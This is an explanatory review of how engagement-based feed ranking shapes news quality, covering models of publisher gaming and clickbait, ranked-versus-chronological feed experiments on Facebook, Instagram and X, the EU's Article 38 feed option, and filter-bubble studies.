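Suppose two publishers compete in the same example. Neither can settle on a fixed plan, because a rival who knew the plan could narrowly outscore it. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy, each publisher chooses its spending at random, with every amount between 0 and 2 equally likely. A publisher that spends 1.4 wins 70% of the time and earns 1.4 on average, so it breaks even.

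The table gives the average for the item the platform shows under each of three ranking rules. Ranking by quality is an ideal, since platforms can't observe quality directly.

| Ranking rule | Cost of a unit of gaming | Quality | Gaming | Reader's benefit | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.2 | 0.95 | 1.94 | 0.00 | 2.89 |
| Engagement | 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.54 | 0.02 | 2.10 |
| Quality | Either | 1.33 | 0 | 2.33 | 1.33 |
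| Random | Either | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Making gaming more expensive lowers quality, because publishers still need gaming to compete and it takes up more of their budget. When a unit of gaming costs 0.2, spending 1.4 buys one unit of quality and two of gaming. When it costs 0.5, the same 1.4 buys 0.6 units of quality and 1.6 of gaming. Immorlica and colleagues prove that the average quality readers consume falls as gaming gets costlier, for the simple formulas above, if readers are all alike and α is large enough. Under the same conditions, engagement ranking matches quality ranking on this average only when gaming is free.

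They therefore suggest that platforms publish their ranking rules, so that publishers waste less effort working out how to game them. But lower quality doesn't necessarily leave readers worse off. In the table, the reader's benefit rises slightly when gaming is harder, because publishers game less, even though quality also falls.

The result also has little bearing on demoting clickbait, which reduces the reward for gaming instead of raising its cost. Suppose the platform in the example, where gaming costs 0.2 a unit, counts each unit as less than a full point of engagement. As long as a unit counts for more than 0.2 points, gaming is still the cheaper way to raise a score, and publishers produce the same items as before. Below 0.2, they stop gaming altogether. Real publishers would respond less abruptly than these straight-line formulas imply, but a mild penalty could still achieve very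 little.

In the table, random selection serves the reader better than engagement ranking, even though nobody makes any effort under it. The paper proves this for readers who are all alike, if a no-effort item has some value to them (α above 0). If it has none, readers get zero benefit under both rules. With two kinds of reader, either rule can serve readers better. In a version of the model based on watch time, engagement ranking can beat random selection when the two groups have similar tolerance for gaming, and can lose when their tolerances are far apart.

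Engagement ranking can even produce less engagement than quality ranking, though not in the example, where readers are identical. The proof assumes many groups of readers with well-separated tolerances, two publishers, and gaming that costs publishers nothing. Each publisher then has to aim at one small group, which justifies little investment. When items are ranked by quality, the same item can compete for all readers, so it is worth investing more in.

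### The test on Twitter

Immorlica and colleagues tested whether quality and gaming rise together, using a survey in which 1,730 people rated the top ten tweets in their personalized feed and in their chronological one. They measured gaming by how much anger readers saw in a tweet, and quality by its number of favourites.

Angrier tweets tended to have more favourites, but the relationship was weak. The rank correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match, was 0.131 in the personalized feeds and 0.086 in the chronological ones. For non-political tweets, it was only 0.048 in the personalized feeds and indistinguishable from zero (0.004) in the chronological ones. In the personalized feeds, the correlation for political tweets alone was 0.092, so both groups had weaker correlations than all tweets combined. Part of the overall correlation therefore probably reflects political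 tweets being both angrier and more popular.

A bigger problem is that favourites are a form of engagement, which gaming is supposed to increase. If anger attracts favourites directly, anger and favourites would rise together even if angry tweets were no better than calm ones. The test's result is consistent with the model but gives it little support.

### What if readers can't judge the item first?

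In the model, readers know how much quality and gaming an item contains before they decide whether to consume it. Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification. It is a large one for news. *News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026), a review of the economic research, describes articles as goods whose quality people can judge only after consuming them, a feature that clickbait depends on.

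If readers in the example couldn't judge the item before clicking, a publisher could use three units of gaming and no quality, at a cost of 0.6, and still get the click. The headline "Harwick pool to close for good after roof collapse", for instance, can attract a click without any reporting behind it. The reader would discover only after clicking that the benefit was −2. Publishers would have no reason to add quality to offset their gaming, so the two would no longer be linked.

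The paper offers another interpretation for platforms that rank by clicks, in which readers quit the platform if their benefit is negative. The platform then has to predict which items would disappoint people and withhold them. If it can't, one publisher's clickbait reduces every other publisher's audience.

There is also some evidence that readers later punish publishers for clickbait. The Media Management and Transformation Centre (2021) at Jönköping University summarizes a study of German news outlets' social media posts. On Facebook, likes and shares rose with an outlet's use of clickbait up to about 21%, then fell. On Twitter, the turning point was about 6%. But the average outlet's level on Facebook was only about 6%, so most could have gained reactions by using more clickbait, and fear of annoying readers would restrain only the outlets that used it most.

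The model also leaves out subscriptions. Capozza and colleagues describe research that found readers who reached a paywall were very willing to pay for news about subjects such as local politics and public health. Engagement figures severely underestimated the demand for investigative journalism. A publisher that depends on subscriptions therefore has a reason to invest in quality apart from competition for clicks, although it may still need the platform to find new subscribers.

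### Deterring inflated click rates

A platform could try to design its ranking so that publishers don't benefit from clickbait. Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2023) study this as a bandit problem in *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation*. In a bandit problem, an algorithm must learn which options work best while it is using them.

Each publisher has an item with a fixed value, μ, to people who click on it. Before the platform starts, the publisher chooses the item's click rate, s, by making the description more or less enticing. Publishers want as many clicks as possible. The platform wants clicks on valuable items, but also wants the click rate to be in keeping with the value. One formula for its gain from each showing is

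gain = sμ − λ(s − μ)²

where λ sets how much it dislikes a mismatch. If λ is 5, the platform's preferred click rate is 1.1μ, so it welcomes a slightly flattering description.

Suppose the best item has a value of 0.8. The platform would prefer a click rate of 0.88, where its gain is 0.67. If the publisher raises the click rate to 1, the platform's gain drops to 0.60. The next-best item, worth 0.7, can give the platform at most 0.51, so a platform that picks the item with the highest gain will still show the inflated one, and the publisher loses no showings by inflating. This happens even when the platform knows every value and click rate exactly, so better prediction alone doesn't solve the problem.

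Kleine Buening and colleagues' algorithm, UCB-S, adds the threat of exclusion. It estimates a range of plausible click rates and values for each item, and shows the item whose value could be highest. It permanently drops an item if its click rate is clearly too high for any plausible value. It also drops items whose click rates are clearly too low, so a dull headline such as "Council approves pool maintenance programme" could be excluded. If it has dropped every item, it picks at random.

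In one mathematical model of publishers competing for clicks, the publisher with the best item chooses a click rate close to the one the platform wants in every equilibrium, and the gap shrinks as the number of rounds grows. Publishers with weaker items exaggerate more because they expect their items to be shown less often, so they have less to lose and the platform has less data to detect the exaggeration.

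In a simulation, four publishers began with click rates of 1 and adjusted them over 20 periods of 50,000 rounds each. Under the UCB-S algorithm, the best publisher settled near the preferred rate and the others stayed further above it. Under an ordinary algorithm, all four stayed close to 1. UCB-S did worse than the ordinary algorithm at first because it had dropped so many items that it often chose at random.

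This method would be hard to apply to news headlines. In a run of 50,000 rounds, the algorithm's margin of error for an item shown 10,000 times is about plus or minus 4.7 percentage points, while Upworthy's average click rate was only about 1.5%. A formula designed for rare clicks would have a narrower margin, but many stories would still be out of date before the platform had enough data. The platform could track publishers instead of individual stories, but a publisher's headlines vary, and the proofs assume a constant click rate.

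UCB-S also needs a reliable measure of an item's value after the click, and an absorbing article with a false headline can score well on reading time. Permanent exclusion also makes mistakes more serious. A penalty that ends when the clickbait stops, like Facebook's, is fairer to a publisher the software has misjudged, but it lets others try clickbait and stop when caught.

### What publishers do when clicks pay more

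According to the Max Planck Society's *Journalism*, online headlines have become longer, more negative and more click-driven over the past 20 years, regardless of the outlet's quality. Competition could have caused these changes, but so could cheaper production or a general change in style.

Experiments on journalists' pay isolate the incentive better. Capozza and colleagues describe one at a Kenyan news outlet, which compared payment by the click with payment by the piece. Writers paid by the click produced less local news and more attention-grabbing political stories, and used less positive language in headlines and articles. In another experiment, German journalists wrote more negative and emotional headlines when they were paid to attract attention. Those headlines attracted more attention, but readers learned less. American freelancers who summarized scientific studies under a similar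 incentive wrote less informative summaries that got more clicks.

When a platform changes how it ranks posts, it alters incentives for a whole industry at once. Garz and Szucs (2023), in *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook*, studied German newspapers after Facebook adjusted its feed in December 2013 and August 2014 to favour informative posts from news publishers. Using the print editions as a comparison, they estimate that the newspapers increased their substantive political news on Facebook by about 30%. The newspapers might have written these stories anyway, so the result is clearer evidence of a change in what they promoted than in what they reported.

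Clickbait was harder to reduce. In the study that the Media Management and Transformation Centre summarizes, German outlets' use of clickbait on Facebook continued its previous trend after the 2014 change, which relied on what readers did after clicking. It began to fall after the 2016 change, which penalized the wording of headlines, but by mid-2017 it was still higher than before the first change. Because the study compares clickbait use over time, other events in late 2016 may have contributed to the decline.

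Facebook's 2017 update seems to have greatly reduced the spread of clickbait. *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines* (2019) cites figures from the analytics firm BuzzSumo on headlines that withhold information. Before the update, the top ones got millions of shares on Facebook. Afterwards, only two got more than 200,000. These figures measure reach, so publishers could still have been writing as many of these headlines as before.

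Twitter made the opposite kind of change in March 2016, when it replaced its chronological feed with a ranked one by default. Dujeancourt and Garz (2023) found that likes for German newspapers' tweets rose by 20% and retweets by 15% within 30 days, compared with the same newspapers' Facebook posts. Engagement rose more for sensationalist content, but the study found no increase in clickbait on Twitter after the switch. The prospect of more engagement doesn't always change what publishers produce, at least not quickly. Twitter's audience had little tolerance for clickbait, and the German outlets were mostly traditional newspapers with reputations to protect.

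Publishers also differ in how well they can adapt. In December 2017 Facebook demoted "engagement bait", posts that beg people to like, vote or share. In *Algorithms and Online News*, Chiou and Tucker (2025) compared visits to 136 news sites from Facebook with visits from Twitter. Visits from Facebook fell by about 14% in relative terms, though the estimate is imprecise. The newest quarter of sites lost the most. Sites that were good at search engine optimization (ranking well in search results) seemed to recover within a month, while the others didn't. Chiou and Tucker couldn't tell whether the skilled sites had stopped posting engagement bait or found a new way to exploit the feed, because they measured traffic, not posts.

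The most detailed evidence on wording concerns political slant. Shen (2025), in *Platforms as Editors*, matched the print and online headlines of articles in 11 major American newspapers with the newspapers' Facebook posts. On 19 July 2022, Facebook announced that it had changed its ranking to show less political content. Over the next three weeks, average views per post fell from about 100,000 to 73,000, but viewers reacted at the same rate as before. This suggests that the drop came from the ranking change rather than a change in readers' tastes.

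The newspapers' posts then moved closer to their print headlines. Before the announcement, each extra point of slant in a print headline went with an extra 0.71 points of difference between the print headline and the post. Afterwards the figure was 0.41. The emotional tone and number of posts didn't change. Shen also built a model of readers, newspapers and the algorithm, and a simulation with it implies that changes to the algorithm could remove about 90% of the slant that newspapers add online. In the model, newspapers can gain from both views and reactions, but Shen's estimates suggest that they add slant only to win views.

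Shen measured slant by scoring phrases on how much more often Democrats or Republicans used them in Congress. A *New York Times* post about a plan to "Repeal the Affordable Care Act" scored as strongly left-leaning, while the print headline, about "Dismantling the Care Act", scored as neutral. Many readers would find the print headline more loaded, and the scores don't measure how faithful either was to the article.

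The Facebook posts didn't become more neutral as they moved closer to print either. When a print headline was slanted, the post kept more of that slant after the announcement than before. Newspapers apparently put less effort into rewording political headlines once Facebook showed them to fewer people.

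## Whether engagement-based ranking shows people worse news

A platform's ranking largely determines how many people see what publishers post. A feed that ranks by predicted engagement will favour good journalism only if people engage with it more than with other posts. Researchers have tested whether such feeds show people worse news by comparing them with chronological feeds, which show the newest posts first. The answer depends on the platform and on what "worse" means.

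### Why a click need not be an endorsement

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a well-meaning party host. A guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, and the host refills it, assuming the guest wants more, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. Refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine.

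In their model, a person reading a feed makes two kinds of choice. An impulsive "system 1" moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. A considered "system 2" decides whether to open the app at all, and whether to stay when impulse doesn't settle the matter. Let v be the average value of an item to the considered self, and W the value of whatever else the person could be doing. After each item, the person still wants more with probability q. With probability p, an item triggers the impulse to carry on regardless, a property the paper calls moreishness. On average,

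items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the time the person wants to spend on the app, and the second covers the time they stay only on impulse. If the net benefit would be negative, they don't open the app.

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1, q is 0.8 and p is 0 (invented numbers). The person views five items and gets a benefit of 2.5. If the platform finds more satisfying stories and q rises to 0.83, the session grows to six items and the benefit to 3. If it finds more moreish stories instead and p rises to 0.5, the session also grows to six items, but the benefit falls to 1.5. The two changes would look equally good in an A/B test that counted items. If p keeps rising until sessions reach 7.5 items, the benefit falls to zero and the person, by then one of the platform's heaviest users, suddenly quits.

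Stories that make people want to read more can also be better stories. If v rises in step with p in the same example, the benefit peaks when sessions last about six items and disappears when they last about twelve. More engagement therefore indicates more benefit only up to a point, which the platform can't identify from engagement alone.

The platform in this model is designed only to benefit its users, so the problem doesn't depend on advertising or greed. The model can't show which real feeds resemble chips and which resemble salad. Finding out requires asking people what they wanted to see or examining what they were shown.

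### Three kinds of worse news

News can be worse because it comes from less reliable sources, because it is angrier or more divisive, or because particular items are false. Any of these can occur without the others. A respected regional newspaper could run the mistaken headline "Harwick pool to close for good after roof collapse" while a site with a terrible record correctly reports that the pool will shut for eight months. A furious post about the council could be accurate in every detail.

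Source reliability is easier to measure on a large scale than tone or truth, because millions of links can be classified using a list of rated publishers. Readers or software can judge tone. To measure truth, somebody has to check each item against the facts, and none of the experimental results below are based on such checks. A finding that a feed has fewer posts from untrustworthy sources is therefore only indirect evidence that it contains fewer falsehoods.

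### Twitter's ranking and what people said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examines tone. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the platform's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order. They judged each tweet's emotions and politics, reported how it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

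The algorithm's tweets were angrier than the chronological ones by 0.47 standard deviations (SD), a measure of the usual spread in the ratings. The gap was 0.75 SD among political tweets alone. The algorithm's tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, both by 0.24 SD. After reading them, people felt worse about their political opponents (by 0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own side. They also felt more of all four emotions in the survey, including happiness.

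Overall, people wanted the tweets chosen by the algorithm slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 SD, but they wanted the political tweets it chose less, by 0.18 SD. Yet Twitter's internal A/B tests had found that the ranked timeline made people spend more time on the platform. For political tweets at least, what people said they wanted seems to have conflicted with what they did.

Milli and colleagues studied tweets in general, not news articles, and didn't measure whether the sources were reliable or the claims true. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. Some of their ratings may reflect their own politics, although GPT-4's judgments of the tweets gave broadly similar results.

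Milli and colleagues also simulated a timeline based on stated preferences. They scored each tweet 1 if the reader wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, then kept the ten highest-scoring of about twenty. The tweets in this timeline expressed more happiness and less anger than those in the algorithm's, and were less partisan. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents. The new timeline contained less hostility towards the reader's side, but about as much towards the other side as the algorithm's did.

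When asked what they want to see, many people ask not to see their opponents. When several tweets had the same score, the researchers tried picking those that weren't hostile to the other side, instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostility without increasing exposure to the reader's own side. The simulation is a limited guide to how a survey-based feed would turn out on a platform, because it had only twenty tweets to choose from, and half of them had already been selected for engagement.

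### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

A much larger project gave researchers access to Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. In one experiment, led by Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan, some consenting users kept the usual ranked feed and others got a chronological one for three months. The table shows how the chronological feed changed the content users saw, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023).

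| Content | Average share of Facebook feed | Change with chronological order | Average share of Instagram feed | Change with chronological order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

The changes are relative, so untrustworthy sources made up about 2.6% of the Facebook feed under ranking and about 4.4% in chronological order. On this measure, Facebook's ranking showed people better sources, but it also showed them much more incivility. A single "quality" score combining the two measures could favor either feed, depending on how each measure was weighted.

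People with the chronological feed also spent about a fifth less time on the platforms. Their daily use was 37% above the average American user's, compared with 73% above for people with the ranked feed. If both groups saw posts at the same rate per minute, the chronological group on Facebook would have seen only about a third more posts from untrustworthy sources, even though the share of such posts in their feeds rose by more than two-thirds.

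None of this had a detectable effect on political attitudes or knowledge, and participants with the chronological feed were no more or less polarized after three months. Guess gave several possible reasons in an interview with Grossmann (2023), *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*. Three months is short compared with the decade or more some people have spent on Facebook, social media is only part of what they read and watch, and untrustworthy sources made up a small part of the feed to begin with.

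A more direct test had the same result. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that cut exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% on both platforms. The reduction had no measurable effect on the preregistered outcomes, even among people who had previously seen a lot of this content. A minority of users saw most of it, while the average user saw little.

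Changes that reduce news from untrustworthy sources can also reduce news from trustworthy ones. In another part of the project, researchers removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6%, but political news fell by more than half, and participants knew less about recent events. Guess explained that most political news on Facebook arrived through reshares, and that trustworthy sources were more common among reshares than untrustworthy ones.

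### Which algorithm did the experiment test?

The ranked feed in the main experiment changed during the study. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, some to make untrustworthy news less visible. The original paper acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results, but didn't report these changes.

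Bagchi and colleagues used separate data from Meta on how often people viewed links to more than a thousand news sources. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. The experiment overlapped with this period, running from 24 September to 23 December, so they argue that the emergency changes could explain a considerable part of the ranked feed's advantage.

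A rough calculation suggests how much the emergency changes could have mattered. The untrustworthy share was 68.8% higher under chronological order, so the ranked feed's share was 59% of the chronological feed's. If the emergency changes had lowered the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, it would otherwise have been about 78% of the chronological feed's (0.59 ÷ 0.76). The ranked feed's share would still have been smaller, but by 22% instead of 41%.

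This estimate could be too high or too low. The experiment started almost six weeks before the drop, so the emergency changes affected only part of it. But election falsehoods may have surged in November, in which case the changes could have suppressed more than 24%. The two studies also defined untrustworthy sources differently. Bagchi and colleagues used a rating service's scores for news sites, while the experiment counted any account with at least two reports of misinformation.

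*Science*, which had published the paper, responded to the criticism with an editorial headed "Context matters in social media" in September 2024, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. It also published a correction to the paper on 6 December 2024, listed as Guess (2024), *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. The percentages in the table are those announced in 2023.

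Facebook's feed combined engagement predictions with rules that demoted clickbait and misinformation, so comparing it with a chronological feed can't isolate the effect of ranking by engagement. The demotion rules may explain why the ranked feed had better sources, while the engagement predictions may explain its incivility.

Ranking purely by popularity could also improve quality if people tend to share better material. *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026) compared simulated feeds ranked by popularity with ones that showed the newest posts first. Popularity ranking raised the average quality score of what simulated Facebook users saw from 0.41 to 0.48, and the result for Twitter was similar. The simulation depends on its assumptions about what people share, so it shows only that popularity ranking doesn't necessarily make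 quality worse.

### News sources on X

Evidence from Twitter, now X, is mixed even when researchers measure similar things. In *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), 243 people used a browser extension in late 2023 that showed them only the algorithmic timeline for one week and only the chronological timeline for another, in random order. The algorithmic timeline contained less news, but its news sources were less extreme and marginally more reliable. The researchers had predicted more extreme and less reliable sources.

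*The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) found that during the 2022 midterm elections, low-quality sites made up a larger share of the links in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one for accounts with left-leaning or neutral networks. It found no evidence of a difference for right-leaning accounts.

The algorithm also reduced the total number of links, which makes such results easy to misread. Suppose a chronological feed has 20 links per 100 tweets, two of them to low-quality sites, and the algorithmic feed has eight links, one of them to a low-quality site. The low-quality share of links rises from 10% to 12.5%, but the number of low-quality links halves. Whether the second feed is worse depends on whether seeing bad links harms readers more than missing good ones.

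Twitter also changed owners in October 2022 and revised its algorithm repeatedly, so both studies could be right about the feed they examined.

Another experiment on X measured the type of source instead of its reliability. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. The algorithm demoted posts by traditional media and promoted conservative content. QUT, an Australian university, reports that right-leaning content increased by 2.9 percentage points and that posts from political activists also increased.

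Gauthier and colleagues' finding is about the types of sources in a feed, not their accuracy. A feed with fewer newspapers and more activists isn't necessarily less accurate, since traditional outlets can be wrong and activists can be right, though many people would call it worse news.

In the X experiment, switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 SD and moved a combined index of political opinions in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD. Among people already using the algorithm, switching it off had no significant effect on either. One reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. The Facebook experiment, which had null results, only switched ranking off, so it could have missed a lasting effect of earlier exposure to ranking. Neither change on X affected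 how people felt about the opposing party.

Hostile tone may affect those feelings more. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) report a ten-day experiment with 1,256 people on X during the 2024 campaign. They used a language model to find posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes, and moved them up or down the feed. Reducing exposure to these posts shifted participants' feelings about the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The experiment didn't test how reliable the sources were.

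### What a platform could use instead of clicks

A platform can rank by other signals, but each has drawbacks and gives publishers something new to exploit. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* notes that Facebook's early algorithm already used clicks, likes, comments and the total time people spent on the site. It also notes that people tend to reproduce whatever behaviour an algorithm rewards.

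Ranking by reading time penalizes headlines on articles that people abandon at once. It probably loses a platform little revenue, since longer visits also attract advertising. But people can spend a long time on something they don't value, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. A publisher can also inflate reading time by leaving the fact readers came for, such as the date Harwick pool reopens, until the last paragraph.

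Return visits may be a better signal. In the model, the considered self decides whether to open the app, so someone who keeps coming back presumably expects to benefit. Milli and colleagues mention a recommender design that uses the timing of people's returns in this way. This signal takes days or weeks to collect, which is slow for news. People could also come back out of habit or because of an unresolved cliffhanger.

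Platforms can survey users directly, and Guess understood that Meta's ranking already took some account of surveys about longer-term satisfaction. Few users answer them, so a platform has to predict how everyone else would have answered. Milli and colleagues' stated-preference timeline was a simulation, so it does not measure lost engagement. Organized groups could abuse a survey by giving low ratings to accurate reports they dislike, and a publisher could score well by flattering its readers' politics.

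A survey about whether people want to see a post also can't show whether it is true. Someone who believed a false report that the roof had collapsed would probably be glad to have seen it. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the feeds of 715 American X users with the values those users said they held, and linked the mismatch to tensions within engagement. Those values are a different kind of stated preference, but comparing feeds with them doesn't show whether the posts are accurate either.

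**Quality scores** rate publishers on their record. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months. One version added news from 95 credible and politically varied sources, matched to each person's interests, until news made up as much as 15% of the feed.

People who got the extra news felt slightly less hostile towards the opposing party (by 0.044 SD) but didn't score significantly higher on news knowledge. They also reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms (by 0.068 SD), perhaps because news is often unpleasant or because it displaced posts they valued. Across all five rankings, daily use changed little, falling by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit and rising by 0.32 minutes on X. The experiment covered only desktop computers, but people do most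 of their scrolling on phones.

Meta's emergency changes to Facebook in November 2020 are another example of quality-based ranking. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) cites an analysis of browsing by 1.3 million Americans, which found that the changes reduced daily visits to low-quality publishers but had little effect on those publishers' monthly traffic. According to Bagchi and colleagues, some Facebook employees have claimed that the company withdrew the changes to protect growth. If so, Meta expected them to slow growth more than Stray and colleagues' results suggest.

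A publisher's score is a poor guide to any one headline. The *Chicago Tribune* would presumably rate well, yet its headline about a doctor who died after a vaccination reached far more people than all the flagged vaccine misinformation on Facebook. An outlet could keep a good rating while putting misleading headlines on careful articles, unless the raters also checked the headlines.

**Chronological order** needs no prediction. Participants who were switched to it spent about a fifth less time on Facebook and Instagram. On X, engagement fell slightly after people switched (0.06 SD), but the change was not statistically significant. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated the same switch month by month and found that chronological order increased engagement in about a third of the months.

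Chronological order is also the easiest rule to exploit, because an account can get more space by posting more often. A newspaper that publishes one carefully checked report on Harwick pool gets one place in the feed, while a site that posts a new rumour every hour gets twenty-four a day. This may partly explain why untrustworthy sources and political content became more common in the Facebook experiment.

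### The right to a feed without profiling

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer an alternative to personalized ranking. Each of their recommender systems must have at least one option that isn't based on profiling, the automated use of personal data to assess things such as someone's interests or behaviour.

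Article 38 doesn't require this option to be the default or to use chronological order. A "most read" list seems to qualify, so the rule restricts personalization more than engagement-based ranking. It also sets no standard for source reliability, tone or truth.

A right to switch feeds is of little use if the choice doesn't last. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom complained that Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the profiled feed, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users choose a feed without profiling and keep it.

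There is little public evidence on how many Europeans use such options. The American X experiment is a rough comparison, since X let everyone choose between two tabs and made the algorithmic one the default. Before the experiment, 24% of participants used the chronological feed. All participants were active users who had agreed to take surveys, so the figure for the general public could be quite different.

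People who switch to a chronological feed also keep the list of accounts they follow. If the old ranking led them to follow a dozen angry activists, the new feed will still show them every post from those activists.

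## Whether personalization narrows what readers see

A feed can use only reliable sources and still leave out most of the news. Eli Pariser, who later co-founded Upworthy, named this problem in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. He warned that software that learns from people's past choices would show them more of the same, until each person saw a different set of information and no longer noticed what was missing.

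His claim contains three predictions that researchers can test separately. Suppose the Harwick newspaper personalizes its home page and stops showing a football fan the report about the swimming pool. The fan's exposure has narrowed. Their consumption has narrowed only if they would have opened that report, so someone who always skipped council news may read exactly what they did before. Readers have less in common if the fan and the parent whose child has swimming lessons used to read about the same council vote and no longer do.

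One of these predictions can be true without the others being true. If the newspaper showed the whole town only football, everyone's news would be narrow, but they would all see the same news. A test also needs to compare what people read with personalization to what the same people would have read without it, because some people already turned straight to the sports pages in print.

### How to measure concentration

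Economists use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to measure how far a few firms dominate a market, and it works equally well for the subjects in a reader's news. It is the sum of the squared shares:

concentration = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Suppose a Harwick reader opens ten articles, five about football, three about the council and two about films. The index is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. It would be 1 if all ten were about football, and 0.25 if the reader split their reading equally among four subjects. Some papers multiply the result by 10,000, which would make this reader's score 3,800.

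Dividing 1 by the index gives an effective number of subjects, here about 2.6. The reader's news is as concentrated as if they had split it evenly between 2.6 subjects. Another version of the effective number uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the next subject is:

effective number = exp(−Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ)

This gives the same reader 2.8, because it attaches a little more weight to the smaller subjects.

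The index overstates concentration when there are few clicks. Someone who opens a single article always scores 1, however broad their interests are. A reader with the tastes in the example would score 0.69 on average after opening only two articles, instead of 0.38. Researchers who compare 20 recommended articles with two clicks will therefore find the clicks more concentrated, even if the reader chose them at random.

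### Earlier audits

Research before the recent experiments gave the filter-bubble claim mixed support. In *Filter bubbles, echo chambers, and online news consumption* (2016), Flaxman, Goel and Rao studied the browsing histories of 50,000 Americans. Social networks and search engines were associated with greater ideological distance between readers, but also with more exposure to the political side each reader liked less. Most news reading came from direct visits to the home pages of readers' favourite outlets.

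Möller and colleagues (2018), in *Do not blame it on the algorithm*, simulated several recommender systems with articles from a Dutch newspaper and found the recommendations about as diverse as the editors' selection. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2023) recorded the results people saw on Google Search and the links they followed. People chose more partisan news than Google showed them, which suggests their own choices contributed more to the slant of what they read than the search results did.

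None of these researchers randomly assigned readers of a news site to a personalized or unpersonalized page, so they couldn't measure how much personalization changed what people read.

### An algorithm against the editors

For *The Editor and the Algorithm* (2021), the economists Claussen, Peukert and Sen ran such an experiment with a large German news site that had more than 20 million visitors a month. Editors chose about 80 articles for the home page and put them in order. From December 2017 to May 2018, software randomly assigned each visit to one of two versions of the page. One kept the editors' order. The other kept the first three articles in place but let an algorithm replace the fourth with any article below it.

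The algorithm used a method Google engineers had developed for Google News. It estimated how likely the reader was to click on each of several hundred narrow categories, based on that reader's past clicks and what other readers were clicking at the time. It then chose an article from the category with the highest estimate. This typically moved an article up ten places.

In a simple comparison of all visits, the algorithm's choices got 1.1% fewer clicks than the editors'. But about a fifth of the sample came from people who visited only once, and the algorithm had no data on them. When Claussen and colleagues compared visits by the same returning reader, the algorithm's choices got about 4% more clicks.

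The editors did better with readers who had visited up to three times before. The algorithm did better after about five visits, and after 50 its choices got 18.5% more clicks. Further data made little difference. For readers whose tastes were close to the average, the algorithm matched the editors even without a personal history.

The algorithm also needed fresh data. Because of a programming mistake, it received no new personal data in the first six days of January 2018, and clicks on its choices fell to 11% below those on the editors' choices. Editors also did better on days with surprising news, such as sudden developments in the talks to form a German government or gold medals at the Winter Olympics. An algorithm that learns from past clicks has little relevant data when a story is unlike previous ones.

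### Did the algorithm narrow people's reading?

Claussen and colleagues calculated a concentration index for each reader's clicks on the fourth slot, using broad categories such as politics, sport and finance. The index was 6% higher when the algorithm filled the slot. The difference was small at first and grew as readers returned, and it was larger for people who had read narrowly before the experiment. Because software assigned the visits at random, the experiment provides better evidence that personalization can narrow consumption than the earlier audits did.

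The effect on a reader's overall news reading was probably small, since the fourth slot received only about 3% of the site's clicks. Suppose the Harwick reader with an index of 0.38 makes 3% of their clicks on one personalized slot. If all of those clicks switched to football, the index for all their reading would rise only to about 0.39. A fully personalized page could have a much larger effect, but the experiment didn't test one.

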